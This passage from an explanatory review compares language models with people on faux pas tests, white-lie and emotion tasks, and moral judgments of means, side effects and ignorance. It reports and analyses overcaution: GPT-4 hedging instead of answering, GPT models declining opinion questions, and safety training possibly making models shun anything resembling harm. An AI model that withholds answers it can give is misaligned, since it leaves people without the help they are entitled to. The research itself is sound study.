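The same experiment gives a simpler measure of habit. Before the question about knowledge, the researchers asked whether anyone in the story had said something they should not have. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, and the last column is the faux pas figure minus the neutral figure.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6 | 19.3 | 64.3 |
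| GPT-4 | 100 | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The three models tie for the highest score in the faux pas column, and people score lowest. The models differ in the neutral column, where GPT-3.5 reported something objectionable in most of the harmless conversations and Llama 2 did so in all of them.

Subtracting one column from the other removes the effect of habit, because a respondent who answers "yes" to a fixed share of stories, whatever they contain, has the same share in both columns and a difference of zero. Llama 2's difference is exactly zero, so its answers to this question carried no information about whether the story contained a faux pas. GPT-4 has the largest difference, so it separated the two kinds of story better than people did. This does not mean that GPT-4 understood the stories better, since some of the people who answered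 "no" to a faux pas story probably noticed the blunder and forgave it.

The knowledge-implied stories produced similar results, with "yes" rates of 30% for people, 28% for GPT-4, 88% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for Llama 2. The slightly higher rates for people and GPT-4 make sense because a few of these remarks are a little awkward. In one story, Ann turns down dinner at Jim's parents' restaurant because she doesn't want them to assume she and Jim are dating.

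The original test also could not reveal a bias in answers to the knowledge question, because the speaker was ignorant in every story. Suppose a model answers "didn't know" with probability *d*, regardless of the story. Its expected score on the original test is *d*, so a model that always gives this answer gets 100%. The second follow-up added stories in which the speaker knows, and these made up half of the total. The model's expected score is then *d* on one half and 1 − *d* on the other, which averages to 50% for every value of *d*.

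Llama 2's habit of answering "yes" and its leaning towards "didn't know" concern different questions, and only the second tendency could raise its score on the original test. The first may still have contributed to the second, though Strachan and colleagues did not test this. The models received all the questions together with the story, including the one asking for the offending remark, which most of Shapira's models got wrong on the control stories. A model that accepts that there was such a remark has to find fault with a harmless one, such as a comment about an alarm clock, and the speaker's ignorance is then a natural excuse.

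The referee who had raised the problem of bias found that GPT-4 also tended to answer "yes". The referee asked it 15 times whether someone in "the story" had said something they should not have, but gave it no story and allowed only "yes" or "no". GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes". When it was given a neutral story and was not limited to those two answers, it answered "yes" only 15% of the time. A bias that appears without a story may disappear with one, which is a reason to measure response bias with real stories.

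### Was GPT-4 wrong to hold back?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that models can pass or fail these tests for the wrong reasons. Llama 2 seems to have got its near-perfect score for the wrong reasons. Whether GPT-4 also got its low score for the wrong reasons depends on how reasonable it was to answer that the story does not give enough information.

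One of the referees thought GPT-4's noncommittal answer was entirely reasonable. The manuscript had illustrated the test with another story, in which Uncle Tom tells people who have made him an apple pie that he doesn't like apple pie. The referee was also unsure about this story, because Uncle Tom might have known what kind of pie it was and assumed that everyone remembered his dislike of apple. The same thing had happened to someone close to the referee, with a banana cake. The referee called it "highly questionable" to treat the test as reliable if it penalises a noncommittal answer.

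The researchers replied that 78.4% of people (40 of 51) had given the expected answer for the apple pie story, the second-lowest rate for any story. The rate for Jill's curtains was 92.2% (47 of 51), and they switched to that example in the published paper. So people do disagree about some of the stories, but hardly anyone answered that it was impossible to tell.

GPT-4's answer is correct if the question is about what the text establishes, because Lisa's ignorance is only probable. The prompt may also have encouraged a literal reading, since it described some of the questions as being about "what happened in the story". But people understood the question as they would in ordinary conversation, where someone who asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new wants to know what we infer from her remark. "No" is a helpful reply to that question, and nobody would take it as a claim to certainty.

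The answer key is also open to criticism. In the competition story, Alice tells Emma that she is sorry about Emma's story, Emma asks what she means, and Alice says "Oh nothing". The question is whether Alice realised that Emma had not heard the results. Alice had not realised this when she first spoke, but she surely had by the end. Both people and models sometimes answered "yes" for this reason, and the researchers accepted that answer for this story only. Leaving the story out did not change the overall pattern.

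Harsh scoring does not seem to fully explain GPT-4's failure. In the supplement, Strachan and colleagues rescored the original answers more generously, giving credit for any that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, such as an answer that the speaker might or might not have remembered. Scores rose only marginally, so most of the failing answers did not mention even the possibility that the speaker didn't know.

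This result fits poorly with the hyperconservatism hypothesis, at least in its simplest form. If GPT-4 had worked out that Lisa probably did not know and then held back, we might expect more of its answers to mention the idea. Perhaps it made the inference and left it out, or perhaps it made no inference until the new question required it to compare the two possibilities. Both accounts predict vague answers to "Did Lisa know?" and correct ones to "Is it more likely that she knew or didn't know?" The follow-ups show that GPT-4 could make the inference when asked, but not whether it had already done so in the original test. Strachan and colleagues lean towards the second account in their discussion, writing that GPT models do not make these inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty.

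### Did training against fabrication cause the caution?

Strachan and colleagues suggest that the caution may come from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up. This is plausible, because a model that has learned not to add details to a text might treat "Lisa did not know" as an added detail if the story never states it. One referee favoured a similar explanation, blaming safety training and describing the faux pas result as a problem with ChatGPT more than with GPT-4 itself.

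But none of the experiments varied the training. Strachan and colleagues write only that the failure "may be" due to these measures, and IEEE Spectrum presents the link as Strachan's hypothesis. The follow-ups support the claim that GPT-4 was overly cautious but provide no evidence about why.

The comparison between the two GPT models counts against the suggestion that learning to avoid fabrication made GPT-4 reluctant to judge what Lisa knew. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was 29 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 at not adding facts that are absent from a given text. GPT-4 should therefore have been the more reluctant of the two, but GPT-3.5 was far more reluctant. This does not refute the suggestion, because the models differ in many other ways and GPT-4's greater ability may have outweighed its extra caution, but it does mean that the suggestion cannot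 explain the results by itself.

Strachan and colleagues also point to evidence that GPT models had become less willing to answer opinion questions over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4 answered 97.6% of such questions in March 2023 but only 22.1% in June. This explanation fits the dates poorly, because Strachan and colleagues collected the faux pas answers in April. If ChatGPT was still running something close to the March version, then GPT-4 was declining to judge what Lisa knew while still answering almost all opinion questions. GPT-3.5 also did worse than GPT-4 on faux pas, even though the same study found that it had become slightly more willing to answer opinion questions.

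A referee also objected that if GPT-4 avoids conclusions that go beyond the text, it should fail the test of hints, where the reader has to work out an unstated request, yet it did better than people on that test. The researchers answered that the hint questions invite open-ended speculation, which language models are good at, whereas the knowledge question requires a commitment to one conclusion. The reply has some force, because "it is unclear" is a more natural answer to "Did Lisa know?" than to "What does she mean?" But it attributes GPT-4's failure to the form of the question rather than to general caution. One could check this by asking an open question about why Lisa said the curtains were horrible, as the adult version of the test does. The referee remained unconvinced by the revised paper as a whole and recommended against publishing it.

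There is little evidence from other models. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of safety training from three small open models and found no significant change in their scores on other theory-of-mind tests. However, safety training is not the same as training against fabrication. Llama 2's chat version was also fine-tuned, but it committed to an answer nearly every time, so fine-tuning does not always make a model reluctant to commit to one.

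A proper test would give the faux pas stories to the same model before and after training against fabrication, and count the noncommittal answers. Outside researchers could not do this with GPT-4, because OpenAI has not released its parameters, but they could with an open model. They could also measure the probability the model assigns to "No" as the first word of its answer. If that probability is high for faux pas stories and low for knowledge-implied ones, but the model still writes "it is unclear", the model distinguishes the two kinds of story without committing to an answer. Strachan and colleagues could not measure these probabilities because ChatGPT's website showed them only the finished text.

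## Do later studies and newer models give a different picture?

Later studies found a much smaller gap between GPT-4 and people than Strachan and colleagues did. On a multiple-choice version of the faux pas test, GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly in English and 79% in Chinese, compared with 80% for people. Under a clinical scoring manual, it scored 92%, compared with 95% for people. But these studies also used GPT-4 versions from 2023, so most of the difference from the earlier results probably comes from the questions, prompts and marking. Scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are scarce.

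### Choosing from a list of answers

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, tested ten language models on eight theory-of-mind tasks. For the faux pas task they wrote 140 stories with four questions each, taking ideas from posts on sites such as Reddit and Weibo. They wrote new stories partly because models may have seen the published ones in training. One researcher wrote each item, another answered it, and they discussed any disagreement, with a third if necessary. GPT-4 translated the Chinese originals into English without seeing the answers, and the researchers checked the translations.

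In one story, Xiao Ming badly wants to win a school composition competition but is absent when the results come out. On Monday the winner, Xiao Hong, tells him that his composition was not bad, "just a bit regrettable". He asks what that means, and Xiao Hong says it is nothing. The questions are:

1. Did anyone say something inappropriate? (Two options.)
2. Which sentence was inappropriate? (Three quotations, or "no one" said anything inappropriate.)
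3. Who won the competition? (Four options.)
4. Did Xiao Hong know that Xiao Ming really wanted to win? (Two options.)

This story is close to the one about Alice and Emma in the children's test, but the knowledge question is different. In the children's version, the question is whether Alice realised that Emma had not heard the results. Alice did not realise this, which made her remark a blunder. A reader could see that Xiao Hong made the same mistake and still be unsure whether Xiao Hong knew how much Xiao Ming wanted to win.

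Chen and colleagues told the models to choose the most likely answer, and to pick a letter at random if the story did not contain enough information. GPT-4 therefore could not reply that the story leaves the matter unclear, as it often did in the tests by Strachan and colleagues. For comparison, 20 graduate students took the Chinese version. The table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly and of stories with all four answers correct.

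| | Questions, Chinese | Questions, English | Whole stories, Chinese | Whole stories, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.4 | – | 47.1 | – |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 78.6 | 75.0 | 46.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 72.7 | 69.5 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 66.8 | 67.0 | 14.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.9 | 58.4 | 4.3 | 7.1 |

Llama 2 scores near the bottom here, although its larger version beat people in the test by Strachan and colleagues. The difference in model size may explain this, but so may the mix of questions, since a habit of answering "didn't know" can help with at most one question in four in this test.

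Models did fairly well on this task compared with most others. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of true-or-false questions, which are easier to guess. If every story has the same options as Xiao Ming's, random guessing would get 37.5% of the questions right. It would get all four right for only about one story in 64, so luck raises the whole-story scores much less.

The students passed fewer than half of the stories. Their score fell by 33 points under the whole-story rule, more than on any other task. Some of the answers are probably debatable. The researchers agreed on 98% of them after discussion, but the students, who took no part in those discussions, matched the key only 80% of the time. In Chinese, GPT-4 passed 65 stories and the students passed 66, though they may have disagreed with the key in different places.

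GPT-3.5 answered 66.8% of the questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 20% of the stories (0.668⁴), but it passed 14.3%, perhaps because it kept missing the same kind of question. When prompted to reason step by step before answering in Chinese, it raised its question score only to 70.5% but passed 35.7% of the stories. The November version of GPT-4 passed 46.4% with or without step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that such reasoning almost never helps on these tests. That may be fair for average accuracy across the tasks, but GPT-3.5 improved substantially on whole faux pas stories.

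### Marking by the clinical manual

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, posted in January 2026, Holl-Etten, Vetter and colleagues gave the adult faux pas test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in English and ten times in German. They wanted to know whether such models could help autistic people interpret social situations.

One of the stories is about Helen, whose husband is planning a surprise party for her. Her friend Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and says, "I was going to wear this to your party!" The models answered the adult test's usual questions, including whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise. The score covered six questions and left out the two comprehension questions. A model got one point for each correct answer, but only if it noticed the story's faux pas. Two people marked every answer independently and settled their differences by discussion.

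The researchers dropped one of the ten faux pas stories because answers to it were often missing, which left a maximum of 54 points. GPT-4 averaged 49.6 in English and 49.5 in German, or 92% in both. GPT-3.5 averaged 45.2 (84%) in English and 43.3 (80%) in German. The human comparison figures come from an earlier study by other researchers, in which 59 neurotypical adults scored 95% and 59 adults with some autistic traits scored 89%.

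The ten repetitions all use the same nine stories, so they add less evidence than new stories would. GPT-4's English total hardly varied between runs (standard deviation 0.5). On the adult version of the story about Jill's curtains, it scored 50 out of 60 in each language, the total it would get by missing the same one of the six questions in every run.

Holl-Etten and colleagues collected these answers in November 2023. The paper appeared more than two years later, when the models were old and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1. The results help explain the earlier disagreement about GPT-4, but they can't be used to predict how a current model would score.

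### Why GPT-4 scored 60% in one study and 92% in another

The three studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the score:

| | Strachan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Holl-Etten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 version** | April 2023 | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| **Answers** | Open | Multiple choice | Open, but with an instruction to give the single most likely answer |
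| **Scored questions** | Knowledge question only | All four | Six, including the knowledge question |
| **Credit** | One point for "no", none for a noncommittal answer | One point per question | One point per question, if the model noticed the faux pas |
| **Control stories** | Not used | No separate score | Not counted |
| **GPT-4** | About 60% | 75% in English, 79% in Chinese | 92% |
| **People** | About 90% | 80% | 95% |

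The difference in GPT-4 versions probably explains little of the gap. Chen and colleagues also tested the June 2023 version, which scored 72% in English and 77% in Chinese, only two or three points below the November version on the same questions. Strachan and colleagues used a version slightly older than the June one, but it would have to be much worse to account for a gap of more than 30 points.

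The choice of scored questions could account for nearly all of the difference. Suppose GPT-4 got the knowledge question right 60% of the time, as it did for Strachan and colleagues, and never missed any of the other five questions in the clinical version. Its score would be (5 + 0.6)/6, or 93%. Even a model that missed the knowledge question every time could score 83%. So GPT-4's 92% does not show that it had stopped giving noncommittal answers about what the speaker knew. Holl-Etten and colleagues marked each question separately, so their marks for the knowledge question would settle this.

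The prompt probably made GPT-4 hesitate less, though. In pilot runs the models had offered several possible answers, so Holl-Etten and colleagues told them to choose the most likely one, be brief, and put themselves in the characters' shoes. Strachan and colleagues had got perfect answers from GPT-4 by asking which possibility was more likely. The multiple-choice prompt also forced a decision.

More lenient marking of uncertain answers seems to matter less, since it barely raised GPT-4's score when Strachan and colleagues tried it. Holl-Etten and colleagues did not deduct points for words such as "maybe", but counted them separately. Such words appeared in about 36% of GPT-4's English answers and 42% of its German ones, compared with 30% and 35% for GPT-3.5. These percentages don't show how often GPT-4 left the question unanswered (for example, "it is unclear whether she forgot"), because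 an answer such as "she probably forgot" contains a marker of uncertainty but still answers the question.

GPT-4 scored 75% in English when Chen and colleagues graded each question separately. Its score would fall to 34% under the rule Shapira and colleagues used, which counts a story as correct only if every question about it is answered correctly. People's scores also fall under that rule, so a model's whole-story score can't be fairly compared with a human per-question score.

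None of the three GPT-4 scores in the table shows whether it could tell a faux pas from a harmless remark. The clinical scoring doesn't count the control stories, so a model that reported a faux pas in every story would lose no points. The multiple-choice questions let a model answer that nobody said anything inappropriate, but the published score is a single average. The best evidence is still the experiment with neutral stories by Strachan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 separated the two kinds of story better than people did.

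### Upsetting remarks, lies and bluffs

Holl-Etten and colleagues also used the Social Stories Questionnaire, in which readers look for a remark that could have upset someone. It has ten stories, each in three sections. Ten sections contain a blatant remark, ten a subtle one and ten none. In one blatant example, Kate visits her old friend Linda after five years abroad and mentions that Linda's face has a few more lines than she remembers.

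GPT-4 found 63% of the upsetting remarks in English and 67% in German. In an earlier study, women found 70% and men 60%. GPT-3.5 found only 20% in English and 28% in German, although it had scored at least 80% on the faux pas test in the same month. The faux pas test gave GPT-3.5 more help, since it could earn points for saying who spoke and how the other person felt, while the questionnaire gave points only for finding the exact line. As on the faux pas test, false alarms don't lower the score, because only the 20 sections with an upsetting remark count.

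In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) used 13 stories that, like the faux pas test, require the reader to work out why someone said something. They gave the stories, an Italian adaptation of the strange stories, to ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4 in early 2024. To pass a story, the model had to judge whether the speaker's statement was true and explain why the speaker made it. GPT-4 passed all 13 and GPT-3.5 passed 11. The average was 11.5 for 54 typical adults and 9.5 for 51 autistic adults. Each model took the test once, and with 13 stories the difference between GPT-4 and typical adults was not statistically significant.

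One of GPT-3.5's two failures resembles earlier ones. Ms Rossi tells Giuseppe that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them, and the correct answer is that this is not true. GPT-3.5 identified her attempt to persuade him, but replied that "we cannot determine the truth of this statement without more details". In the other story, Max asks his brother Simon, a notorious liar, where his racket is. GPT-3.5 identified the lie but answered that Max might still look in the place Simon named. In both cases it made part of the inference but did not reach the expected answer. Among autistic participants, 47% failed the first story and 39% failed the second, though not necessarily for the same reason as GPT-3.5.

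The models did worse when Attanasio and colleagues asked them to name the emotion a character would feel in 58 short situations. GPT-4 got 66% right and GPT-3.5 got 53%, compared with 69% for typical adults and 61% for autistic adults. Both models often missed sadness and anger, even after the researchers asked them to be as precise as possible.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most published faux pas scores are for models released by 2024, not the models people use now.

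*UniToMBench* (2025) reports faux pas scores for GPT-3.5 and two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers ran the questions with and without a prompt designed to make the model take a character's perspective.

| | Ordinary prompt | Perspective-taking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.9% | 9.3% |

The smaller GPT-4o model did better with the ordinary prompt and worse with the other one, so which model looks more capable depends on the prompt. GPT-3.5's score of 9.3% probably doesn't reflect its understanding. With the same prompt, it scored 5% on recognising typical emotional reactions, whereas Chen and colleagues had found it about 90% accurate at this. It may often have failed to answer in the expected format.

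The study with the most recent models, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, on 46 theory-of-mind tasks in Chinese and English. Average accuracy across all tasks rose from about 45–55% for the Llama 2 models to more than 80% for the best models of late 2025. On the group of tasks that includes faux pas, irony and lies, most results were between 80% and 95%. On many questions of the kinds that earlier researchers had used, the 22 models' combined accuracy was 90% to 100%.

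These results suggest that newer models would do well on the older faux pas questions, but they don't cover the one GPT-4 had trouble with. Each of the 127 faux pas items contains a faux pas, and the model only has to pick the inappropriate words from four options. It can do this without considering what the speaker knew, and a tendency to see a faux pas everywhere would not lower its score. Tong and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to write most of their items, and revised or discarded some on which its answers differed from those of human annotators. That could give GPT-5.1 an advantage over the other models.

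Another of their tasks, which comes closer to the missing question, tests whether a model understands that what characters know depends on what they have seen or heard. GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on it, but 96% on questions about emotions that characters were hiding. A model may therefore still be much better at recognising feelings than at working out who knows what. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on the faux pas test. GPT-5.1 had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so it might do better if it could write out its reasoning first.

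*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models a related test, on white lies. It used 100 conversations in which someone says something false, usually to spare another person's feelings. Four of the models were trained to reason before answering: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. All nine did substantially worse than people. Reasoning did not consistently help, and some reasoning models did worse than ordinary models from the same family.

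Liu and colleagues conclude that the models could track what each character knew but often failed to use this to understand the lie and its motive. The conversations are also much harder to follow than a faux pas story, as they average about 33 turns and more than 1,000 tokens, and characters leave the room while others discuss the truth. Someone who tells a white lie knows the truth and hides it out of kindness, whereas Lisa hurts Jill because she does not know whose taste she is criticising. A reasoning model could therefore misjudge the motive for a white lie and still recognise Lisa's ignorance.

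## Do models judge accidents more leniently than deliberate harm?

Models probably do judge accidents more leniently, but the evidence is indirect. In a 2026 study about patients who had damaged their own health, models held a patient much less responsible if the patient could not have known about the danger. This affected the models' judgments more than people's. Two earlier studies, MoCa and OffTheRails, also compared models' moral judgments with people's, but they mostly test whether it matters if harm is a means to someone's goal or a side effect. In both cases, the person knows the harm will follow. Few published experiments seem to give models matched stories of accidental, attempted and intentional harm.

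### What MoCa found about means and side effects

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people and language models the same yes-or-no questions about 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. They asked whether someone or something caused the outcome in 144 of the stories, and whether an act was morally permissible in the other 62. Twenty-five people answered about each story, and two experts labelled the factors that the original researchers had varied.

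In one of the causal stories, a company lets Lauren use a weak computer only in the mornings and Jane only in the afternoons. Jane ignores the policy and logs on at nine while Lauren is using the computer, which crashes. Nie and colleagues report that 92% of people said Jane caused the crash. In one of the moral stories, an explosives expert sees a teenager who is about to set off a charge by accident. The expert can save the crowd below only by dropping a cinder block on the teenager's head, and 72% of people said this was permissible. Only the teenager would cause harm by accident, but the question is about the expert, who kills on purpose.

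The experts labelled the agent's awareness only in the causal stories, where being aware means knowing that one is breaking a rule or doing something unusual. MoCa can therefore show whether Jane would seem less of a cause of the crash if she had never heard of the policy, but not whether her act would seem less wrong. The moral stories have a different label, for whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it. The teenager's death is a means because it stops the explosion.

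Nie and colleagues measured each factor's effect by taking the average rate of "yes" answers for stories with one label and subtracting the average for stories with the opposite label. For example, people answered "yes, it was the cause" about 25 percentage points more often when the event was labeled abnormal.

People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means. None of the models clearly showed this preference, though some resembled people more on other factors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were less accepting of harm done by personal force, such as pushing someone. Compared with the other models, these two and Anthropic's first Claude model were much more accepting of harm that would have happened anyway. Nie and colleagues plotted the effect of awareness for each model but drew no conclusion about it. In discussing the causal stories, they concentrated on abnormal events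 and the kind of rule a character breaks.

A side experiment suggests one reason the preference is missing. Nie and colleagues gave passages from the stories to an older model, GPT-3.5-davinci-v2, and asked it to label them as the experts had.

| | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|
| Aware or unaware | 97.2% | 53.5% |
| Means or side effect | 57.9% | 62.5% |

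The model could tell almost perfectly whether someone knew what they were doing, but it distinguished means from side effects no better than if it had given the same answer every time. A model can't give moral weight to a distinction it can't recognise, so its failure to treat side effects differently need not reflect a moral view. Its accuracy on awareness is encouraging for stories about accidents, but a model could recognise that someone acted in ignorance and still not judge them more leniently.

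GPT-4's disagreements with people seem to have had a different source. Nie and colleagues read its explanations for ten moral stories where it disagreed, and found the facts right in all ten. They concluded that the larger models applied fixed principles whatever the circumstances, and tended to prefer doing nothing even when acting would save more lives.

The null result for side effects is not strong evidence that models ignore whether harm is a means or a side effect. The stories came from separate papers, so those in which harm is a means also differ from the others in many unrelated ways. With only 62 stories, the analysis could also easily miss a modest effect.

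GPT-4 matched people's verdict ("yes", "no" or divided) on 41.9% of the 62 moral stories, more than any other model. But a program that always answered "not sure" would have matched 46.8%, because people were divided on 29 of the stories. GPT-4 did better on the stories where people largely agreed. In pairs of one story that people found permissible and one that they did not, GPT-4 favoured the permissible one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half.

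### One park, eight stories

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of mismatched stories by building theirs from a template. The template is a small causal diagram with slots for an action, a good result, a harm and something else that could cause the same harm. GPT-4 filled in the slots, and the researchers joined the pieces into stories. The resulting collection, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios with eight versions each, or 400 items in total.

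In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park. The work would improve the facilities, but residents would lose a place they love for a while. Three things vary:

| | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| **Role of the harm** | Means: improving the facilities requires taking the park away from residents | Side effect: the renovation improves the facilities and also takes the park away |
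| **Avoidability** | Avoidable: if Noor does not renovate, residents keep the park | Inevitable: they would lose it anyway, because the city has ordered construction |
| **Action** | Noor renovates the park | Noor's colleague is going to renovate it, and Noor does not prevent this |

Choosing one version from each row gives the eight stories. Noor should look worst when she renovates and the harm is both avoidable and a means to her goal. If the city would have closed the park anyway, her decision makes no difference to the residents, and most people would presumably blame her less.

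The researchers had 100 people rate ten of the scenarios in all eight versions. People indicated on five-point scales how much they agreed that Noor's conduct was morally permissible and that she intended the negative outcome. The table shows how much each change moved their ratings, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Permissible | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means instead of side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
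| Avoidable instead of inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting instead of failing to prevent | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged the harm more intentional and less permissible when it was a means to an end and when Noor could have avoided it. They judged causing harm slightly more permissible than failing to prevent it. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they treated the difference as no real effect.

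Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated harm as less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to an end or was avoidable (the first two rows). Across individual stories, the correlations between a model's ratings and people's ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, and were lower for intention than for permissibility. Each model's ratings could therefore account for between 19% and 34% of the variation in people's (the squared correlations), so the models agreed with people far more about the general direction than about particular stories.

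Fränken and colleagues report that the models often gave the intention question a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. This partly explains the weaker match on intention. A low rating is defensible in Noor's case, because the story includes both the park's closure and the residents' disappointment in the harm, and a careful reader could say that she intended only the closure. She may need the park empty to work on it, but the residents' disappointment doesn't help her.

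GPT-4 therefore distinguished means from side effects here, but showed no clear sign of doing so in MoCa. The difference may be entirely due to the matched stories, which make a small effect easier to detect. The wording may also have helped, because the stories in which harm is a means contain the phrase "as a means to", so a model does not have to work out the harm's role. GPT-4 was not good at working this out. When asked to write both kinds of story in one answer, it often confused them, so the researchers had to request them separately.

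*Off The Rails*, a 2023 workshop paper by Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, reported an earlier version of the experiment with less clear results. The researchers had not controlled the severity of the harms, which ranged from tired schoolchildren to the killing of a child. Severity strongly affected how permissible people found a harm, but whether the harm was a means to an end had no clear effect. GPT-4 tracked the factors when rating intention but was inconsistent about permissibility, and Claude 2 showed no clear pattern on either. The later experiment used only mild harms, so the agreement it found between models and people may not extend to deaths and injuries.

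MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* argues that the apparent agreement disappears under closer examination. Its main evidence comes from experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025), who compared standard ethical vignettes with new stories that bury the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoid morally loaded language. Noor's story is clearly of the easier, standard type, since the phrase "faces a moral dilemma" appears in its first sentence.

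A model can also respond to deliberate harm without considering anyone's intentions. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark that tells models which moral principles should take priority, found that models followed the stated priorities more readily when pulling a lever caused harm indirectly than when a transplant story required a more direct act. People make a similar distinction between harm as a side effect and harm as a means. But the benchmark's researchers suspect that safety training has taught models to avoid whatever looks like harm, and directly harming a patient looks more like harm than pulling a lever does. A model that does this could condemn accidentally poisoning a friend as strongly as doing it deliberately.

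### What a direct test would need

Noor knows about the closure in all eight stories, so none of them is about an accident, and a model could match people perfectly on OffTheRails and still fail to excuse an honest mistake. People care much more about whether someone knew they would cause harm than about whether a known harm was a means or a side effect. Making the harm a means lowered permissibility ratings by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In Young and Saxe's poison and allergy stories, intentional and accidental harm differed in wrongness by more than four points on a seven-point scale. The scales and stories differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference between the two effects.

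A direct test would use all four versions of the story about Grace and the white powder. Subtracting a model's rating for accidental harm from its rating for intentional harm would show how much it excuses ignorance, and would remove part of any response bias, as subtraction did for the faux pas stories. The test also needs the attempted-harm version, to check whether the model condemns trying to harm someone when nobody gets hurt.

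Negligence also complicates the human ratings in such a test, because some readers of Grace's story may suspect that she should have checked the powder. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most studies of intention and outcome have not varied, measured or controlled for negligence, so psychologists know much less about its influence, particularly on judgments of people who cause accidents.

Suppose that people and a model would both rate a blameless accident at 1.5 and a careless one at 4. If a fifth of people assume that Grace was careless, the human average is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.0. A model that treats the accident as blameless answers 1.5 and appears more lenient than people, although it applies the same standard. A model that treats the accident as careless answers 4 and appears harsher, again with the same standard. A fair comparison therefore needs a story that makes clear whether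 Grace was careless, for instance one in which the powder comes in a factory-sealed packet marked "sugar". Alternatively, researchers can ask people and models whether Grace took enough care and compare the ratings of those who gave the same answer.

Comparisons also need to match the question and the kind of act. Outcomes matter more in some kinds of judgment than in others, as *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) also concludes, and people excuse some accidents more readily than others. In an example from *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026), people judged accidentally washing one's mouth out with urine to be only slightly less wrong than doing it on purpose.

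One experiment varies negligence but leaves out what the person knew. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated an earlier study of how ordinary people decide whether someone was careless, with language models in place of the people. Legal economists often judge carelessness with the Hand formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Skipping a $100 repair that would remove a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss is negligent under this formula, because the expected loss is $200. The alternative is to ask whether other people usually take the precaution. The paper reports that models, like people, gave substantially more weight to what others usually do than to cost.

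This suggests that models have learned the ordinary standard of carelessness, which they would need to tell a blameless accident from a careless one. It doesn't show that they would judge either kind of accident more leniently than deliberate harm.

### Patients who could not have known

The closest published test of that concerns kidneys. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, adapted stories from an earlier study of people in which two patients need the same transplant. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs or smoked, and has since stopped. The stories give B one of three levels of knowledge:

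- B knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure.
- B did not know but could easily have found out, and most people in B's community knew.
- B did not know and could not easily have found out, and most people in the community did not know either.

The middle case is close to negligence, and the last is close to an innocent accident. The researchers tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families. They ran seven of them both with and without reasoning before the answer, for a total of 19 configurations.

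Models rated the patient who could easily have found out much like the one who knew, but they gave the patient who could not have known substantially lower ratings for responsibility and fault. People's ratings hardly changed across the three cases. On every question, nearly every model configuration was more sensitive to the patient's knowledge than people were. The models therefore distinguished culpable from innocent ignorance, as a good test of accidents would require, and this evidence suggests that they excuse innocent ignorance more readily than people do.

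Hosseini and colleagues added three cases in which a person or an AI system had wrongly told B that the behaviour was safe for the kidneys. Models judged this patient about as leniently as the one who had no access to the facts, and the source of the advice made little difference. These cases are the closest to Grace's accident, because she holds a false belief about the powder rather than merely lacking the information that it is poison.

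The lack of variation in people's ratings is odd, given how much a character's beliefs mattered in the welding and poison stories. Hosseini and colleagues cite Cushman for the view that people often rely on intuition instead of reasoning about what someone knew, but belief was the strongest influence in Cushman's data.

The stories themselves may better explain why the models differed from people. Someone who smokes without knowing about the risk to the kidneys is still responsible for smoking, so ignorance should not change the answer to that question much. The stories also rule out only knowledge of kidney failure, and people may doubt that an adult could drink heavily without suspecting any danger to health. If so, the models differed partly because they took the stories more literally.

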